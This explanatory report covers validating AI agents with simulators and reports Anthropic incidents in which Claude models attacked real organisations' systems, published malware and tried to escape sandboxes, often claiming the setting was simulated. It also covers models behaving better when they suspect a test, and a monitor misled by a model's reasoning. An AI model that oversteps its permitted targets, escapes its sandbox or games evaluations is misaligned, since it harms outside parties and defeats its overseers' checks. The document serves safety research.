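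A simulator can look realistic and still be wrong about what matters for the task. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) concludes that engineers who test a car's sensors in simulated rain need task-related measurements as well as realistic inputs. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, similarly argue that common scores for video-generating simulators reward realistic images but ignore whether the simulated world responds correctly to the agent's actions. They propose a scale of levels, L0 to L4, that a learned simulator would have to move up before its results could count as evidence of safety.

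Engineers can also choose their real trials more carefully. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests methods for allocating 100 trials on a real robot. A statistical model of the results so far helps choose the next combination of camera angle, table height and object position. This can produce a better estimate from the same number of trials, but the rule of three no longer applies directly, because the trials are not a random sample.

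### Many simulated trials and a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. Applied to a simulator, it estimates the real success rate as follows:

estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) in matched trials

Suppose the cooling agent stays within the limit in 95 percent of 10,000 simulated hours. Engineers repeat 100 of those hours in the building, where the agent's success rate is four percentage points lower than in the simulator. They subtract the four points and estimate that the agent would stay within the limit in 91 percent of hours in the building. The 10,000 simulated hours make the 95 percent figure precise, and the 100 repeated hours correct the simulator's average bias.

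Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this with a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. Each analysis used 60 matched results and hundreds or thousands of simulated trials with other objects. They compared the resulting confidence intervals with intervals from real trials alone:

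| What the arm was doing | Correlation between real and simulated results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, varied objects | 0.72 | Over 25 percent |
| A second policy, varied objects and four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20 percent |
| The second policy, without the hardest starting position | About −0.05 | None |

For the first policy, 700 extra simulated trials narrowed the average interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for the second policy, which was checked with up to 50,000 simulated trials, the main method improved little beyond 5,000, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 matched results.

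Badithela and colleagues also write that the method is worth using only when the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. If real and simulated results are equally spread out, the correlation between them must be above 0.5. An operator can estimate this correlation from a small set of matched trials before running a large simulation.

The guarantee assumes that the real and simulated objects come from the same population. The team took most of the simulated objects from a different collection, so the guarantee holds only approximately for its robot. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to delicate robot tasks, and *X4Val* (2026) describes a related method that can use data without matched trials, such as results from other places or from earlier versions of a policy. This method could suit a company with many data centres.

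These savings are useful for ordinary success rates. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that measuring one rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials, so a 25 percent reduction would leave 75. But for rare failures, the method still relies on the simulator being accurate, which is what needs checking. If a failure happens once in 10,000 trials, 60 matched trials will almost certainly not include one. The correction for that failure is then zero, and the estimate is the same as the simulator's rate. By the rule of three, 60 matched trials without a disagreement are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 5 percent.

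### Models written faster than people can read

For rare failures, much of the evidence of a simulator's fidelity has to come from understanding how it works. An engineer who knows how heat moves through a building can predict some effects of a chiller failure that has never happened there. Understanding a simulator in this way requires a model that people can read, and AI systems may soon write most such models.

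Ammann reports that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that people's ability to verify it has not kept up. She cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line program for analysing biological data, a job estimated to take engineers 2 to 17 weeks. If a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, reading 16,000 lines would take more than a working week, so the reviewer could not keep up with an agent that produced a new version every day.

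People therefore can't oversee such models by reading every line. Under Ammann's plan, software would check the proofs so that people could concentrate on the specifications and the assumptions around them. A cooling model might have 16,000 lines of code but depend on only 60 assumptions, such as how much heat each server gives off and how much hot air leaks back into the cold aisle. Two engineers could examine 60 assumptions in a few days, if a trusted program had checked that the code follows from them.

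ARIA's programme has moved from building a gatekeeper to building tools, and it is funding research on how people could do this work. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann calls for auditing tools, some of which would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Others would point them to the choices that most need attention and show where each change came from. The aim is for a small team to audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents. Ammann's thesis gives no figures for how many errors reviewers find with such tools.

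Omissions are the hardest errors for a reviewer to find. A list of 60 assumptions may omit a door that technicians prop open, as the designers of Castle Bravo left out the contribution of lithium-7. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring models that software can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss. This would help confirm that a description matches the code, but both could omit the door. A second AI system could search for situations where a rival model predicts overheating and the original does not. If both systems learned from the same textbooks, they might overlook the same thing, so the engineers should also walk through the building.

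Reviewers also get tired. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and someone who has approved 50 sound assumptions may read the next ten less carefully. An audit every few months is easier to do well than hundreds of approvals a day, but that advantage disappears if an AI system rewrites the model every day. An operator could limit the number of new versions to what reviewers can handle, but the model would then be less accurate some of the time.

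### Where people can do the job

How well people can oversee a simulator depends mainly on how quickly its errors show up in the real environment, how much harm a missed error does, and whether that environment stays the same long enough to measure.

| Environment | Can people oversee the simulator's fidelity? | Measurement that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Software that engineers can copy and reset | Mostly yes, because they can run thousands of trials cheaply | Many failures that appear only in the live system |
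| Cooling and similar physical plant | Yes for common errors. For rare ones, only with an audited model and an independent fallback | Reviewers missing most errors that researchers plant in a model |
| Road traffic | Partly. Developers can measure injuries, but deaths only after long use | Simulated rates of serious crashes, published before launch, that match later records in several cities |
| Customers and others who adapt to the agent | Not yet | Forecasts that stay accurate for months after people have adapted |
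| Actions nobody can try on a small scale | No, not by measurement alone | A long record of correct forecasts for similar actions, including their milder failures |

The case for overseeing the simulator is therefore strong when it models a data centre's temperatures and weak when it models the centre's customers. In the weak cases, checking the agent's plans or internals doesn't become easier, so operators would have to limit what the agent may do.

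Researchers could measure the quality of human audits now. They would have AI systems write simulators of a small server room, with lengths from 1,000 to 100,000 lines, and plant errors in them, including both wrong numbers and omissions such as a missing door. Experienced engineers would review the simulators with and without auditing tools, and the researchers would record what share of each kind of error they found and how long it took. If engineers with the tools found nearly all the omissions even in the longest simulators, people could oversee AI-written simulators much larger than they could read. If the share fell steadily with length, operators would have to restrict gates to simulators short enough for people to review in full.

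## Agents that take the real world for a simulation

An agent that has practised in an accurate simulator can still do harm if it doesn't notice that it is now acting in the real world. A cooling agent may overheat thousands of simulated servers during training, with no consequence except a low score. If it mistakes the real building for another simulation, it may be just as careless there. In 2026 some AI models said they were in a simulation while they were breaking into real computer systems. Anthropic, which had built them, tried to find out whether they believed this.

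### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can attack computer systems. In a typical exercise, the model has to find information hidden on a fictional company's machine. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, covering six runs, in which a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the exercises.

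Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. In all four of its runs it recognised that the company was real and continued the attack, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. It had written early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it later dismissed this concern, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the setting was staged. The third model, a research prototype, also treated its targets as simulated for most of its run, but it stopped when it concluded that one of them was real.

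Anthropic at first mostly blamed the set-up, since the models arguably had good reason to think that everything was simulated. It revised that view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), conceding that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. By then it had found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how the incidents look, but it has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to the others.

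### Belief or excuse?

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real when it had no stake in the answer. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run separately, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly took its surroundings to be real in only 1 percent of its actions, called them simulated in 72 percent, and did not address the question in the rest.

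Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after the model had committed to its plan, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged the possibility. About 200 actions later, 15 percent did, and by the time it published the software, almost none did, even though there were more signs by then that the internet was real.

The researchers then went back to the moment before the model committed to the plan, edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and let the model continue. In 88 percent of the continuations, the model wrote that its target might be real, up from about 11 percent. But it still acted outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time, with or without the edits. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet made it drop the original plan every time, though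 it sometimes still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

For Mythos 5, then, the simulation looks more like an excuse than a reason, but for the research model it may have been a reason. Anthropic restarted that model from the point where it had recognised a real company, and supplied the start of its next thought. The model always backed off within ten turns if that thought began with a statement that the company was real, and never did if it began with a statement that everything was simulated. Without either statement, it backed off only 5.5 percent of the time, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

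Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed how often Opus 4.7 acted against it (69 percent before, 67 percent after). The model responded to permission instead. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23 percent, and an instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

An operator therefore can't make an agent careful just by convincing it that the building is real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. Instructions also become less effective after more turns. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing the model had read, but in 40 percent when it was three turns old.

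### Newer and older models in a replica

Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malware or deceiving a person. In a second set of tests on ordinary programming work, it counted attempts to escape the sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
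|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures. But on the first measure they did worse than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which had attacked real systems, so the table shows no steady improvement. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the testing software is designed to provoke bad behaviour.

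In every harmful run, the model's output had correctly identified something about the situation as fake. This problem is hard to study in a simulator because a model that acts ruthlessly in simulations but carefully in reality gets the same score as one that can't tell the two apart.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look safer than it is. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Anthropic held back the full results of one group of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 chances to commit blackmail and other crimes. The model often remarked that it was in a test, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real situations (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Upstox, Claude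 Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected scrutiny, though Anthropic called the effect moderate.

Training against bad behaviour may not solve this. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes training that made two OpenAI models scheme about 30 times less often. The models also became more aware of their situation during this training, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. Telling a model that the situation is real is not enough either. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, an ICML 2026 paper, found that models still suspected a test after researchers told them they were deployed. The paper suggests that models act as they think researchers expect, and that this behaviour can be mistaken for scheming.

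Suspicion tends to make models more careful in those safety tests, but in the hacking exercises, models that said they believed nothing was real did more harm. A developer correcting a simulated result for this effect would therefore not know which way to adjust it.

### Testing an agent and checking an action

Suppose the cooling agent runs for 1,000 simulated hours and never proposes a dangerous fan speed. That result applies to the building only if the agent makes its choices in the same way there, and test awareness undermines that assumption. This problem adds to the sim-to-real gaps that researchers measure, because the agent's behaviour can change even when the simulator predicts every temperature correctly.

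A simulator gate can judge a particular action without that assumption. If the agent proposes cutting the fans to 20 percent, the gate calculates what that would do to the inlet temperature. The result is the same whether the agent is careful, careless or convinced that the building is simulated.

How many dangerous settings the gate lets through still depends on how often the agent proposes them. Suppose the gate wrongly clears 2 percent of dangerous settings, and that one proposal in 1,000 was dangerous during testing. At 288 proposals a day, the gate would let through about two dangerous settings a year. If the agent takes the real building for a simulation and one in ten of its proposals is dangerous, the same gate would let through about four a week.

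The action also has to be fixed, like a fan speed or a list of commands such as those VERID runs on its digital twin. A program the agent has written, or a request to a second agent, may not be fixed, because it could lead to different behavior in the simulator than in the building. Running either in a simulator is again a test of a policy, so the gate would have to check each command as the program or the second agent issues it.

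A gate also can't block actions taken through a channel it doesn't cover. If the cooling agent can send email, it can ask a technician to switch off a chiller, and a gate that checks only fan speeds won't stop it. People can easily overlook a channel, as the testers did in the Anthropic incidents. They thought the models couldn't reach the internet, and a simulator they had built would probably have contained the same mistake. It would have predicted that a command sent to an outside address would reach nobody, so the gate would have allowed it. To prevent this, a gate has to refuse any action whose destination its simulator doesn't model. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that an environment is sealed before each evaluation, and to have the model look for a way out under close supervision.

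Finally, the gate needs inputs that the agent can't distort. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had persuaded the monitor too. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. A cooling gate should therefore take temperatures and loads from sensors that the agent can't alter, and ignore the agent's assurance that a hall is empty for maintenance.

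### Was simulation to blame?

The open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they continued despite evidence that the systems were real. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model also took unauthorised actions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* roughly treats the incidents as failures of containment that reveal little about simulators, since no model had decided to break out. Anthropic agrees that a sealed network would have prevented all four incidents.

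Training explains more of the behaviour. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 to accept failure on impossible tasks, but released a version without this training because its staff found that one more usable. It now thinks this was a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, a copy given more of this training averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. Models also acted recklessly without treating their surroundings as simulated. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real, and the early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. It had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it going.

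Milder cases that Anthropic reported in October don't settle whether agents mistake the real world for a simulation. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts them into four kinds, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting round restrictions on data, but none of the four is defined by a belief that the website was simulated. Models filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that this happened after practice environments failed to load. The models may have taken the real form for the practice one, or they may just have used the first form that worked.

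There is still some reason to suspect that training in simulations leads models to mistake the real world for one. Anthropic says that because many of its training environments are simulations, its models may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly, that a website or program was simulated. This became rarer as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently. The two explanations also overlap, because the flawed tasks that may have taught the model to cut corners were simulated.

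To separate them, researchers could make four copies of one partly trained model. Two would finish their training entirely in simulators, and the other two would do many of the same tasks in a small real server room. One copy in each pair would also practise accepting that a task is impossible. All four would then work in an unfamiliar real room, on a cooling task that they could complete only by using controls their instructions forbade. In some runs the researchers would tell the agents that the room was real, in others that it was simulated, and in the rest they would say nothing either way. Independent cut-off switches would prevent damage.

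The researchers would compare how often each copy used the forbidden controls. They would need about 300 runs per group to distinguish a rate of 30 percent from one of 20 percent. If the copies trained only in simulators broke the rule more often, even after the researchers told them the room was real, simulated practice would be part of the cause, and developers would need to give agents some practice in the real world. If both kinds of copy behaved alike, and the rate depended on the false statement and the practice in accepting failure, the problem would lie in the set-up and the training, and developers could keep using simulators while they fixed both.
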